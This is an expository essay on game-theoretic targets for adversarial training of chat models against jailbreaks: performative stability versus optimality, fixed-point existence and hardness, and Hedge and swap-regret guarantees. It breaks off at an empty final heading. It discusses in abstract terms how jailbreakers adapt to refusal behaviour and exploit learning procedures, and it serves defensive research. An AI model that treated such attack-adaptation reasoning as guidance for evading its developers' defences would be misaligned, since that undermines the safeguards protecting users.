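# Equilibrium conditions and no-regret guarantees as targets for robust training

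## Training a system whose opponent reacts to it

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning system harder to fool. The developer looks for inputs on which the system fails, adds them to the training data with the correct answers, and trains again. Developers of language models use it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent. This is difficult because attackers choose prompts that work on the current model, and when the developer trains one weakness away, attackers look for another.

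So "the system does well on the attacks" has at least two meanings. It may mean that no other system would have done better on the attacks that this one attracts, or that no other system would have done better on the attacks that the other system would itself have attracted. These requirements can select different systems. Game theory and learning theory each supply a target, an equilibrium condition and a no-regret guarantee, and how the two relate depends on details that are easy to leave unstated.

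*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards agency NIST, defines a jailbreak as an attack through the user's own prompt, intended to get around restrictions on a model's output. It uses the broader term "adversarial example" for a modified input that makes a trained model misclassify or misbehave. In adversarial training, as it describes the method, the developer generates new adversarial examples throughout training. Using stronger attacks in training makes the model more resilient, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and always takes more computing.

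Adversarial training helps, but attackers still get through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training against diverse attacks "a standard but flawed defense" and cites a competition whose participants found over 60,000 exploits against 19 production systems. It also credits developers with greatly raising the effort an attack takes. Results vary considerably between companies. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tried widely accessible jailbreaks on frontier systems in two areas, weapons of mass harm and offensive hacking. Some systems resisted the families of jailbreak it tried, while others had numerous weaknesses.

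### Why one measure of success becomes two

In ordinary supervised learning a developer has a model with parameters θ and a loss function ℓ(z; θ), which scores how badly the model does on a single case z (an input together with its right answer). The expected loss, or risk, is the average of that score over cases drawn from some distribution Q:

Risk(θ, Q) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from Q.

The best model is the one with the lowest risk, because the data distribution Q does not change in response to the model. A program that tells cats from dogs, for example, does not change the animals. A developer can compare two such programs by running both on the same collected pictures, and the one that does better is also, sampling error aside, the better one to deploy.

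*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed Q with a map D(·) that assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) that arises once somebody deploys that model. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the people reacting are attackers, D(θ) describes the induced attacks, meaning the inputs that the defender meets because it chose θ. (For a chat model, D(θ) also contains the innocent requests.) *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) makes this connection to attacks explicit. When an attacker searches for the smallest change to an input that flips a given model's answer, the result depends on θ, so the search defines a D(θ).

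A best response is the choice with the lowest expected loss against a given, fixed distribution of attacks. With that term in hand, the two meanings of doing well become two inequalities. A model θ meets the equilibrium condition if it is a best response to its own induced attacks, so that for every alternative θ′

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)).

It is the lowest-loss choice if for every alternative θ′

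Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)).

The two inequalities differ only in the last prime mark. In the first, the alternative faces the attacks that θ provoked, while in the second it faces the attacks that it would provoke itself. Perdomo and colleagues call the first property performative stability and the second performative optimality, and in general neither implies the other. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, both inequalities reduce to the supervised learning criterion, so there is no need to choose between them in a task like classifying photos of cats and dogs.

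A small example from the same paper, with no attacker, shows that a model can meet the equilibrium condition without having the lowest loss. A coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where X is a visible feature equal to +1 or −1 and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. The forecaster announces the probability ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The equilibrium condition gives θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the lowest loss comes from θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), so the two agree only when ε is zero. When μ = ε = 0.2 and X = 1, the equilibrium forecaster announces 75 per cent, the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is 0.1875. The lowest-loss forecaster announces about 83 per cent, the coin lands heads about 77 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is about 0.183. Exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the loss by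 more than the forecast's inaccuracy raises it.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways a model can achieve low loss. In learning, the model fits the current data well, while in steering, its deployment shifts the data toward cases that are easier to predict. A defender who trains on whatever attacks come in is learning. To steer, the defender would choose a model partly because it avoids encouraging certain attacks.

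Adversarial training, as developers usually practise it, learns from the current attacks but does not account for how they will change in response to each step. Kehrenberg and colleagues identify it with a procedure in which the defender takes a step that lowers the loss on the current attacks, lets the attacks change, and takes another step. If the procedure converges, it converges to a model that meets the equilibrium condition, but it does not test whether some other model would have provoked easier attacks.

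D(θ) describes what attackers actually do, which may be far from the worst they could do. Vassilev and colleagues report a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods found in the academic literature. Vassilev and colleagues also cite Tramèr and colleagues, who got past 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each. How sophisticated the attacks are therefore depends partly on who is attacking and how much they know.

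In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits first and the attacker replies with full knowledge of the defence. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer similarly argue that assuming full knowledge is usually too pessimistic, since email providers and credit card companies do not publish complete descriptions of their security measures. The lowest-loss choice is the defender's solution to such a game, with D(θ) as the reply.

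The notation also simplifies the problem by making D(θ) depend only on θ, and not on how long ago the model was released or what came before it. For a deployed language model, this is at best an approximation over some period, because jailbreakers share tricks and remember them.

### The question in the 2017 forum post

Ryan Carey raised the problem for adversarial training three years before Perdomo and colleagues. His short post *Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning*, dated May 3, 2017, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, describes an idea from the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. Carey starts from the view that a safe system should have parts that analyse how it might go wrong. He takes training on adversarial examples as a model of this and asks what equilibrium such training might reach.

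His setup has six ingredients:

- a set X of examples and a set Y of labels for them;
- a set W of hypotheses, from which the defender picks one, w;
- a rule g by which nature assigns the true labels;
- a function f that takes the chosen hypothesis to a distribution over examples, with more weight on those that will give it difficulty;
- a loss function ℓ, which scores a hypothesis on a labelled example.

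W corresponds to the set of possible θ, and f and g together make up D(θ). In Carey's setup, the attacker chooses the examples, but neither the attacker nor the model changes the correct answers, whereas the model does change them in the loan and coin cases. Carey's setup fits jailbreaks well enough, since clever wording doesn't turn a request for a nerve agent into one the model should grant.

Carey then defines h(w) as the set of hypotheses with the lowest expected loss on the distribution f(w), which are the best responses to the attacks that w provokes. He proposes that the defender choose a w* that belongs to h(w*). This is the equilibrium condition, and at least one such w* exists under some assumptions about continuity and convexity. The advantage of such a w* is that the defender need not change it in response to the examples the adversary selects. Carey notes that the result supplies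 no algorithm and that finding such a point would generally take a great deal of computation and data.

He also notes that w* may not be the hypothesis with the lowest loss, because the adversary might produce easier examples for some hypothesis that is not an equilibrium. He then remarks, without naming an application of either kind, that some applications will require the equilibrium condition, while in others a defender can settle for having "no regret" when its hypothesis is compared with the others it might have picked.

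He also does not say which attacks the defender's alternatives should be judged against. "No regret" means, roughly, that the defender could not have done noticeably better by choosing differently. That comparison could use the attacks that actually occurred or the attacks that the other choice would have provoked, and learning theorists have a separate notion of regret for each. The standard usage of the term suggests the first, but the post's preceding sentence, about easier examples, suggests the second.

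### Two ways of refusing a request

An invented example shows how much this matters. A company has two candidate chat models. When Model A refuses a request, it tells the user which part it objected to and why. Model B gives the same short refusal every time. Model A is more useful to honest users, who can see what went wrong and rephrase. It is also more useful to attackers, who learn from each explanation what to disguise next. Model A therefore provokes refined attacks, while Model B provokes crude ones because its refusals teach attackers little. The losses below include both the harm from successful attacks and any loss of usefulness to honest users.

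| | Refined attacks (provoked by A) | Crude attacks (provoked by B) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, explains refusals | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model B, refuses uniformly | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the company deploys A, it faces refined attacks and its loss is 0.4. B would have lost 0.5 on those attacks, so A is the best response to the attacks it induces and meets the equilibrium condition. If the company deploys B, it faces crude attacks and its loss is 0.2. A would have lost only 0.1 on those attacks, so B fails the condition, even though the company's loss is half what it would be if it deployed A.

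A is better than B by 0.1 in each column, so a test that runs either collection of attacks against both models will rank A first. Each model does 0.3 worse against the refined attacks than against the crude ones. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, a company that moves from A to B loses 0.1 in learning and gains 0.3 in steering.

Suppose the company starts with B and follows the usual routine of collecting incoming attacks and retraining on them. The logs contain crude attacks, A does better on them, and the company switches to A, expecting its loss to fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The attackers then refine their methods, and the loss rises to 0.4. B would do even worse on the refined attacks in the new logs, so the company keeps A. It can't learn from the data it now collects that it was better off before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a position to an echo chamber. The company can check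 the equilibrium condition using only data from its current deployment. But to find out whether A is the lowest-loss choice, it has to know what attackers would do to B, which requires either deploying B or having a good model of the attackers.

B does better than A only because its attackers use crude attacks, which give B a loss of 0.2, rather than refined ones, which would give it a loss of 0.5. They may be unable to work out refined attacks without A's explanations, or may not find the effort worthwhile. But if they can practise on another company's model that gives explanations and then use what they learn against B, B's loss is 0.5, and the company that chose B should have chosen A. So it matters a good deal whether a uniform refusal keeps attackers ignorant or only delays them, and the table does not show which.

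Which of these models has no regret depends on how Carey's remark is read. If regret is measured on the attacks that actually came, A has none, since B would have done worse on them, and B has a regret of 0.1. If regret is measured on the attacks that each alternative would have provoked, A has a regret of 0.2 and B has none. On the first reading, "no regret" for a single model deployed once is the same as the equilibrium condition, so the two options Carey offers are identical.

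## The equilibrium condition

To test a model against the equilibrium condition, a developer asks what the next round of retraining would do. Let G(θ) stand for the set of best responses to the attacks that θ induces (Carey's h). One round of retraining replaces θ with a member of G(θ), so a model that meets the equilibrium condition is a fixed point of G: the developer can retrain and keep the same model. Real training never finds an exact minimum, so Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, also define an approximate version, which lets the model fall short of the best response by a small amount δ:

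Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ min over θ′ of Risk(θ′, D(θ)) + δ.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) match fixed points, which satisfy the equilibrium condition, to Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could gain by changing only its own choice. They match the lowest-loss choice to a Stackelberg equilibrium, the solution of the game in which the defender commits first. The defender can always commit to the fixed point, if there is one, so the lowest-loss choice never does worse than an equilibrium.

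Kehrenberg and colleagues picture the risk as a surface over a square, with the model in use along one side and the model that provoked the attacks along the other. To check for equilibrium, the developer holds the attacks fixed and varies only the model in use, which traces a single line across the square. To find the lowest-loss choice, the developer has to search the diagonal, where the two models are the same. A point can be the lowest on its line without being the lowest on the diagonal, and vice versa, so neither property implies the other.

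We can reach the same answer with calculus. If a defender changes θ slightly, the loss changes both because the model handles the same attacks differently and because the attacks themselves change. At an equilibrium away from the edge of the set of models, the first effect is zero, while at the lowest-loss choice the two effects add up to zero. In the coin example, the first effect is zero at a forecast of 75 per cent, but raising the forecast would still lower the loss through the second effect.

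If attackers react only weakly, the two targets are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any equilibrium and any lowest-loss choice is at most 2Lε/γ, where ε measures how much the data change in response to the model, L measures how strongly the loss depends on the data, and γ measures the curvature of the loss. Jailbreakers react strongly, so the bound is probably not very informative for them.

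### When the attacker gains what the defender loses

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the attacker chooses the distribution of attacks Q that makes the defender's loss as high as possible. Suppose that θ\* is a best response to Q\*, and that Q\* is the worst distribution for θ\*. Then for every other model θ

max over Q of Risk(θ\*, Q) = Risk(θ\*, Q\*) ≤ Risk(θ, Q\*) ≤ max over Q of Risk(θ, Q).

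The equality holds because Q\* is the worst case for θ\*. The first inequality holds because θ\* is a best response to Q\*, and the second because a model's worst case is at least as bad as its result on Q\*. So θ\* has the lowest worst-case loss of any model. Since a zero-sum attacker always inflicts the worst case, θ\* also has the lowest loss against such an attacker. The second effect above disappears because the attacker has already pushed the loss to its maximum, where a slight change in the attacks barely changes the loss.

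The refusal example was not a zero-sum game, since a zero-sum attacker would have used refined attacks on Model B as well.

Real jailbreakers are not exactly zero-sum opponents. They care about their own time, and most of them, unlike the developer, don't care whether the model annoys honest users. Whatever their motives, a zero-sum equilibrium still guarantees that the loss of θ\* does not exceed Risk(θ\*, Q\*), as long as their attacks belong to the set that the developer considered. But the developer loses the assurance that no other model would have done better against them.

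### Why a fixed point exists

Ryan Carey's proof in *Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning* has four steps and needs three assumptions. The set of models must be compact and convex, meaning it is bounded, includes its own edges, and contains every average of two of its members. The loss must be continuous, and convex in the model, so that the loss of an average of two models is never higher than the average of their losses. The attacks must vary continuously with the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove the same result in the same way.

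1. Every model θ has at least one best response, because a continuous function on a compact set reaches its minimum.
2. The best responses to θ form a convex set. The expected loss is an average of convex functions and is therefore convex, so if two models both reach the minimum, everything between them does too.
3. The set of best responses does not jump away as θ moves. If a sequence of models approaches θ, and their best responses approach some θ′, then θ′ is a best response to θ. This property, called upper hemicontinuity, follows from Berge's maximum theorem.
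4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers exactly this situation: a map that sends each point of a compact convex set to a non-empty convex subset, and that has the property in step 3, has a fixed point.

With a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, the theorem is easy to see from a graph of the best responses to each θ. Responses can't be below 0 or above 1, so the graph starts on or above the diagonal, where the response equals θ, and ends on or below it. The graph has no gaps, because wherever several responses tie, convexity means that every value between them is also a best response. The graph must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

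There may be several fixed points, and the proof does not show that retraining leads to any of them.

In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the set of models is unbounded, the loss is squared error, and the outcome is always 1 + θ. The best response to θ is θ + 1, so the defender keeps raising θ forever. If the developer caps θ at 10, then 10 becomes a fixed point, but only because the cap prevents the defender from moving to 11.

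### A threshold with no fixed point

Another of their examples violates the assumption that attacks are continuous. In Farina and Perdomo's version, the defender chooses a number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome z is 0 if θ > ½ and 1 otherwise, and the loss is (z − θ)².

The outcome is 0 if θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise, and the best response equals the outcome. No θ is a best response to the outcome it causes, so no model meets the equilibrium condition. A defender who retrains on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and each of these models has the worst possible loss, 1, once deployed. The lowest-loss choice is θ = ½, with a loss of ¼.

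The example also describes an attacker. Let z be one of two kinds of attack, and let θ be how strongly the defender expects kind 1. The attacker uses whichever kind the defender expects less, which maximises (z − θ)². This is a zero-sum game, so by the argument above an equilibrium ought to sit at the lowest-loss choice, θ = ½. But at ½ both attacks do equal damage, and the rule makes the attacker use kind 1 every time, which gives the defender a reason to raise θ. If the attacker tossed a fair coin at ½ instead, the defender's best response would be ½ and the equilibrium would exist. D(θ) allows only one reply to each model, and its reply at ½ is kind 1 rather than the coin toss.

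Jumps like this are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite data from Wisconsin public schools, which help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate changes abruptly at that cutoff.

### Do neural networks meet the assumptions?

Boundedness is the easiest of the three. *DUEL* (2026), which trains a Challenger and a Solver against each other on reasoning about images, argues that weight decay and gradient clipping keep the weights in a compact set. This is reasonable because weight decay shrinks the weights at every step and clipping limits how much a step can increase them, so with plain gradient descent the two together bound their size.

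The best responses do not form a convex set in the space of network weights, so step 2 of the proof fails. If a developer swaps two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, the network computes the same function as before. But the average of the old and swapped weights usually computes a different function and performs worse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a game that is convex in the players' policies, meaning the probabilities they give to each action, and notes that an equilibrium among policies may not correspond to any single set of weights.

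Non-convexity can rule out even an approximate equilibrium. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves this with the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which is lowest when the model θ is far from the attack z. In a simple case, θ lies between 0 and 1 and the attackers always place z exactly on θ, so the defender's loss is 1. If the attack stayed where it was, the defender could lower the loss by at least ¼ by moving θ to the farther end of the interval. Every model therefore misses the equilibrium condition by at least ¼. So does every mixture (a probability distribution from which the defender draws a model for each use), as long as the attackers see the draw.

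If the attackers have to choose z before they know which model the defender has drawn, this game does have an equilibrium. The defender uses θ = 0 half the time and θ = 1 half the time, the attackers choose z = ½, and the expected loss is ¾. Glicksberg's theorem, which *DUEL* relies on, guarantees such an equilibrium in any zero-sum game with compact sets of choices and a continuous payoff, without requiring convexity. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) similarly proves that approximate equilibria exist when both the classifier and the attacker can randomise. For neural networks, these results can often guarantee an equilibrium between two randomising players, but not that a single fixed network meets the condition.

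Whether the attacks vary continuously with the model depends on who the attackers are. Someone who uses the easiest prompt that works will switch abruptly to another as soon as a small change in the model blocks it. Many attackers with different skills would not all switch at once, so their mix of prompts might change fairly smoothly. But attackers also share prompts that work, which makes them switch at the same time.

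Some results put their conditions on the model's predictions instead of its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining converges for some losses that are not convex in the weights, if the data change smoothly with the model's predictions. This condition fits attackers better, because they normally see a model's answers and not its weights. But the paper also says that in many applications people react to decisions made from the predictions. A decision such as whether to refuse depends on a threshold, so attackers' reactions to it may not be smooth.

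*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) criticised theorists for analysing the equilibria of adversarial training only in toy models, such as linear classifiers. Since then, *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) has proved that two sufficiently wide two-layer networks, starting from suitable random weights and taking turns at gradient steps, will very probably reach an approximate equilibrium. The game must be zero-sum and have a hidden convex structure, which means that each network's loss is convex in its outputs, though not in its weights. A large language model has far more than two layers, and nobody has shown that its game with jailbreakers has this structure.

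### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which repeated retraining does reach an equilibrium:

εβ/γ < 1.

- ε is the sensitivity of the attacks. If two models are a distance d apart, their induced attacks differ by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far.
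- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the input changes.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, a minimum for how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point.

Retraining any two models on the attacks each induces leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. The best response shifts less when curvature is high and more when the attacks are sensitive to the model. The condition requires enough curvature to keep the ratio below 1, so that repeated retraining converges to a single equilibrium. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the equilibrium at least a thousandfold, but with a ratio of 0.9, about a third of the distance may remain.

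In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, the ratio is 0.2 and the best response to θ is 0.2 + 0.2θ. A forecaster who starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and quickly approaches the equilibrium value of 0.25.

Retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ and so has no curvature. The only equilibrium is 0, and a defender who starts anywhere else jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. In an example from Anagnostides and colleagues, the loss is half the squared error, which has plenty of curvature, but the outcome is always −θ and the ratio is exactly 1. The defender then alternates between θ and −θ.

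The condition is strict even for simple models. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that uses logistic regression on ten features to predict defaults, while applicants adjust three of those features in response. Of the sensitivities they tried, only ε = 0.01 satisfied the condition. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the formula has no positive γ to use. A developer can add curvature by penalising models that move far from some reference point, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may remove the equilibria worth finding.

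### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

When retraining can fail, probably no other procedure is efficient in the worst case either. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in January 2026 that finding a single model that approximately meets the equilibrium condition is PPAD-hard in this setting.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may take extremely long to find. The usual illustration is a huge network of one-way roads in which every junction has at most one road in and one road out. The searcher starts at the beginning of a road and has to find an end. Following the road always leads to one, but the road may be exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is a problem in this class, and researchers have no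 efficient method for it and don't expect one.

The proof uses a simple defender whose best response to a model θ is the outcome g(θ) that the model causes, so an equilibrium is a fixed point of g. It then takes any map T whose fixed points are hard to find and defines g(θ) as a mixture of mostly θ and a little T(θ). This g has the same fixed points as T, but the mixing lowers the ratio εβ/γ to barely more than 1. How far above 1 the ratio has to be depends on the precision the defender wants. For a tolerance of δ = 0.001, the theorem gives hard cases with a ratio of about 1.07.

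They also show, without relying on any unproved assumption about PPAD, that the number of retraining rounds may grow exponentially with the number of parameters for any procedure that learns about the attackers only by submitting a model and seeing the best response to its attacks. For a ratio of exactly 1 or very slightly above, they give an efficient algorithm that works even where plain retraining cycles.

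These results cover the worst case, and real attackers may be easier to deal with. Carey points out that zero-sum games with a finite list of choices are easy to solve by linear programming. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find equilibria in the standard form of strategic classification, in which people spend resources to change their features and get a better result from a classifier, but they suspect it is easier. Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness result by letting the defender use a mixture. Aiming for the lowest loss does not avoid the difficulty, because the lowest-loss choice in strategic classification is NP-hard to find, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that even a classifier that no single changed label would improve can be hard to find.

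### A robust equilibrium that training misses

In the cases so far, either the game had no equilibrium or the defender was reacting to an arbitrary rule. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a zero-sum game that has a good equilibrium, but adversarial training never reaches it.

The defender trains a linear classifier to separate two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each feature has mean μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the features are independent given the class. The attacker can shift each feature by up to a budget b. If b is at least |μ|, the attacker can remove or reverse the feature's correlation with the class, and Balcan and colleagues call the feature non-robust. Training alternates between full best responses. The attacker finds the most damaging shift for the current classifier,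 and the defender then fits the best classifier to the shifted data.

Suppose that a feature's average in the positive class is μ = 0.01, that the attacker can shift the feature by at most b = 0.02, and that the classifier gives it positive weight. The attacker shifts the feature down by 0.02 in the positive class, so its average becomes −0.01, and the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight or none. If the weight is negative, the attacker's best move is to shift the feature up. The average becomes 0.03, and the classifier's next weight can't be negative. Balcan and colleagues prove that weights on non-robust features can never keep the same sign from one round to the next. If there are many such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the classifier keeps relying on them and training does not converge.

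At the equilibrium, the classifier gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. The attacker shifts each of these features by exactly μ, which is less than the full budget. The feature's average is then zero in both classes, so the defender has no reason to use it. This is the same tie as in the threshold example. Once the weight is zero, every shift of that feature does the same damage, but only some shifts give the defender no reason to change the weight. In adversarial training, the attacker uses the largest shift whenever the weight is not zero, so it never produces the attack that would sustain the equilibrium.

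A defender can find the robust classifier by minimising the worst-case loss directly, with the attacker's response written into the loss function. Balcan and colleagues compared this with ordinary adversarial training on artificial data, where one robust feature predicted the label correctly 70 per cent of the time and 2,000 non-robust features each carried a little information about it. Adversarial training produced a classifier with 100 per cent accuracy on ordinary data and zero under attack. The direct method produced one with 70 per cent accuracy in both cases.

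They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, the direct method reached about 80 per cent accuracy under attack and adversarial training about 20 per cent. The two methods did about equally well when the defender took only one gradient step per round, but adversarial training got worse as the number of steps increased. Developers usually train in small steps, so the theorem describes an extreme form of what they do. The direct method needs a formula for the attacker's best reply, which exists for linear classifiers but not for deep networks.

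### Later work on non-convergence

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AT-Field*, object that features in deep networks are not independent, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. They look instead for cycles between batches of training examples. An adversarial example can resemble, in the network's internal representation, an ordinary example from another class. If the two are in different batches, a step that helps with one can undo progress on the other. To prevent this, they match each adversarial example with the most similar ordinary example and train on both together. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this raised ordinary accuracy from 82.25 per cent with the method they built on to 83.07 per cent, and accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 48.33 to 48.58 per cent. These gains are small, so conflicts between batches are probably not the main limit on robustness.

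*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* connects the problem to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on new data gets worse as adversarial training continues. The paper attributes this to non-robust features that the network memorises after the developer lowers the learning rate, and compares them with the false features in the linear game.

A genuine cycle can be hard to tell from the ordinary randomness of training. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) describes a way to check. BB84 is a protocol for sharing secret keys using quantum signals. The paper trains an eavesdropper and a detector in turn, each against a frozen copy of the other. It measures how often the detector's decisions change between rounds, and compares this with how much they vary when the detector retrains several times against the same eavesdropper.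 It then trains a completely new eavesdropper against the final detector. Developers of language models could do the same, since a defence that stops the attacker it last trained against may still fail against a new one.

Changing the game can also make training converge. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, which studies models that grade each step of a chain of reasoning, adds a penalty to both players' objectives. It states that methods which look a step ahead before each update converge quickly to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game. That equilibrium generally differs from the original game's. The guarantee applies to policies, not to network weights, and the paper does not claim to have found the equilibrium in practice.

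## The no-regret guarantee and what it compares

The equilibrium condition applies to one model or mixture and the attacks it provokes, whereas a no-regret guarantee limits the total loss of a procedure that chooses a model repeatedly over a run. The defender may never settle on one model.

Suppose that attacks z₁, z₂, …, z_T arrive one at a time and that the defender uses model θ_t on attack z_t. The defender's external regret is

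Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t; θ),

where both sums run over all T attacks. The first sum is the defender's loss. The second is the loss of the best single model on the same attacks, chosen with hindsight. The defender has no regret if the difference grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per attack tends to zero. The total can still grow. A defender with 100 extra breaches after 10,000 attacks and 1,000 after a million is doing what the guarantee requires.

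### Hedge and its bound

No procedure can guarantee low regret if attackers know which model they are about to face. If the defender has two models with different weaknesses, attackers can breach whichever one is in use every time. The defender then suffers T breaches in T rounds, while using the better of the two models throughout would have led to at most T/2 breaches from the same attacks. So the defender has to pick a model at random each round, and attackers must choose their attack before they know which model was picked, though they may know the probabilities.

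Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, is the standard procedure for this setting. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, describe it for losses between 0 and 1. With N models, it works as follows:

1. Give every model a weight of 1.
2. For each attack, draw a model with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Find the loss ℓ that each model has on that attack, and multiply the model's weight by e^(−ηℓ).

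The learning rate η controls how quickly the defender turns away from models that fail. Step 3 uses every model's loss, so the developer has to replay each logged attack against all of them. For single prompts, replaying the attack only takes compute. But in a conversation, the attacker's later messages depend on the model's earlier answers, so a replay tests the other models on a conversation they would not have had.

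The proof compares two bounds on the total weight. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) uses a version of the same argument, which it describes as standard.

- **Upper limit.** The total weight starts at N. Each attack multiplies it by the average of e^(−ηℓ) over the defender's mixture. By Hoeffding's lemma, this average is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the defender's expected loss on that attack. After T attacks, the total weight is therefore at most N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the defender's total expected loss.
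- **Lower limit.** The total weight is at least the weight of the best model, which is e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is that model's total loss.

The lower limit can't exceed the upper one. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the defender is slow to abandon bad models. A large η makes the second term large because the defender overreacts to individual attacks. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

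L − L\* ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With 10 models and 10,000 attacks, and a loss of 1 for each breach, the defender can expect at most about 107 more breaches than the best single model. The learning rate is about 0.043, so each breach lowers a model's weight by about 4 per cent. The bound grows slowly with the number of models, reaching about 186 with 1,000 of them. With 10 models and a million attacks, it is about 1,073, or roughly one extra breach per thousand attacks. Some derivations, including the one in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), use a cruder inequality and get a bound twice as large.

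Mourtada and Gaïffas note that no algorithm can improve on the rate √(T ln N) in the worst case. A defender who doesn't know T in advance can get a regret bound of √(T ln N), or about 152 in the example, by lowering the learning rate over time. This version also does well against attackers who don't adapt. If the attacks come from a fixed distribution and the best model's average loss is at least Δ lower than every other model's, the defender's expected regret against that model is at most (4 ln N + 25)/Δ however many attacks arrive, or about 342 for 10 models and Δ = 0.1.

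### A guarantee relative to the models available

The bound compares the defender only with the models in its set. If the best of the ten would have suffered 6,000 breaches in 10,000 attacks, Hedge guarantees the defender an expected total of at most about 6,107. If all ten share a weakness, perhaps because the developer trained them on the same data, attackers can exploit it every time. The defender would suffer 10,000 breaches and still have zero regret. So a no-regret guarantee is of little use without evidence that at least one model in the set does well.

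*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the bound for losses that can be larger than 1. With the best learning rate, the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If the worst breach counts as 1,000 ordinary ones, the bound in the example is about 107,000, which allows about 107 of the worst breaches, and for some deployments even one would be too many.

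The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised another problem with such benchmarks in *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on Arbital. A system that predicts some trivial detail far better than people do could get every important prediction wrong and still match people overall. Christiano suggests comparing the system with simple modifications of itself, such as a team in which people consult the system but use their own judgment on important decisions. He calls this unsatisfying, though it rules out the behaviour in his example.

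Swap regret also compares the defender with modifications of its own behaviour. A modification here is a rule φ that replaces each model with a model, possibly the same one. For example, φ could replace Model 1 with Model 3 wherever the defender used it and leave everything else alone. Swap regret is the most that any such rule would have saved:

Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over φ of Σ ℓ(z_t; φ(θ_t)).

External regret allows only rules that replace every choice with the same model, so it can't exceed swap regret. Internal regret allows only rules that replace one model with one other. According to *On Local Regret* (2012), swap regret is at most N times internal regret.

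In the following invented example, the defender uses Model 1 for 100 attacks and Model 2 for another 100. The table shows how many breaches would occur with each model.

| | Attacks while Model 1 is in use | Attacks while Model 2 is in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Model 3 | 10 | 60 | 70 |

The defender suffers 60 breaches, 10 fewer than the best single model, so its external regret is −10. But it would have suffered only 40 if it had used Model 3 in place of Model 1, so its swap regret is 20.

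An attacker can exploit that difference. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) explains that a strategic opponent can manipulate procedures that keep only external regret low, while procedures with low swap regret resist this. For instance, an attacker might send attacks that one model handles well until the defender relies on that model, then exploit its weakness. But swap regret is much harder to keep low.

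### Which attacks the alternative faces

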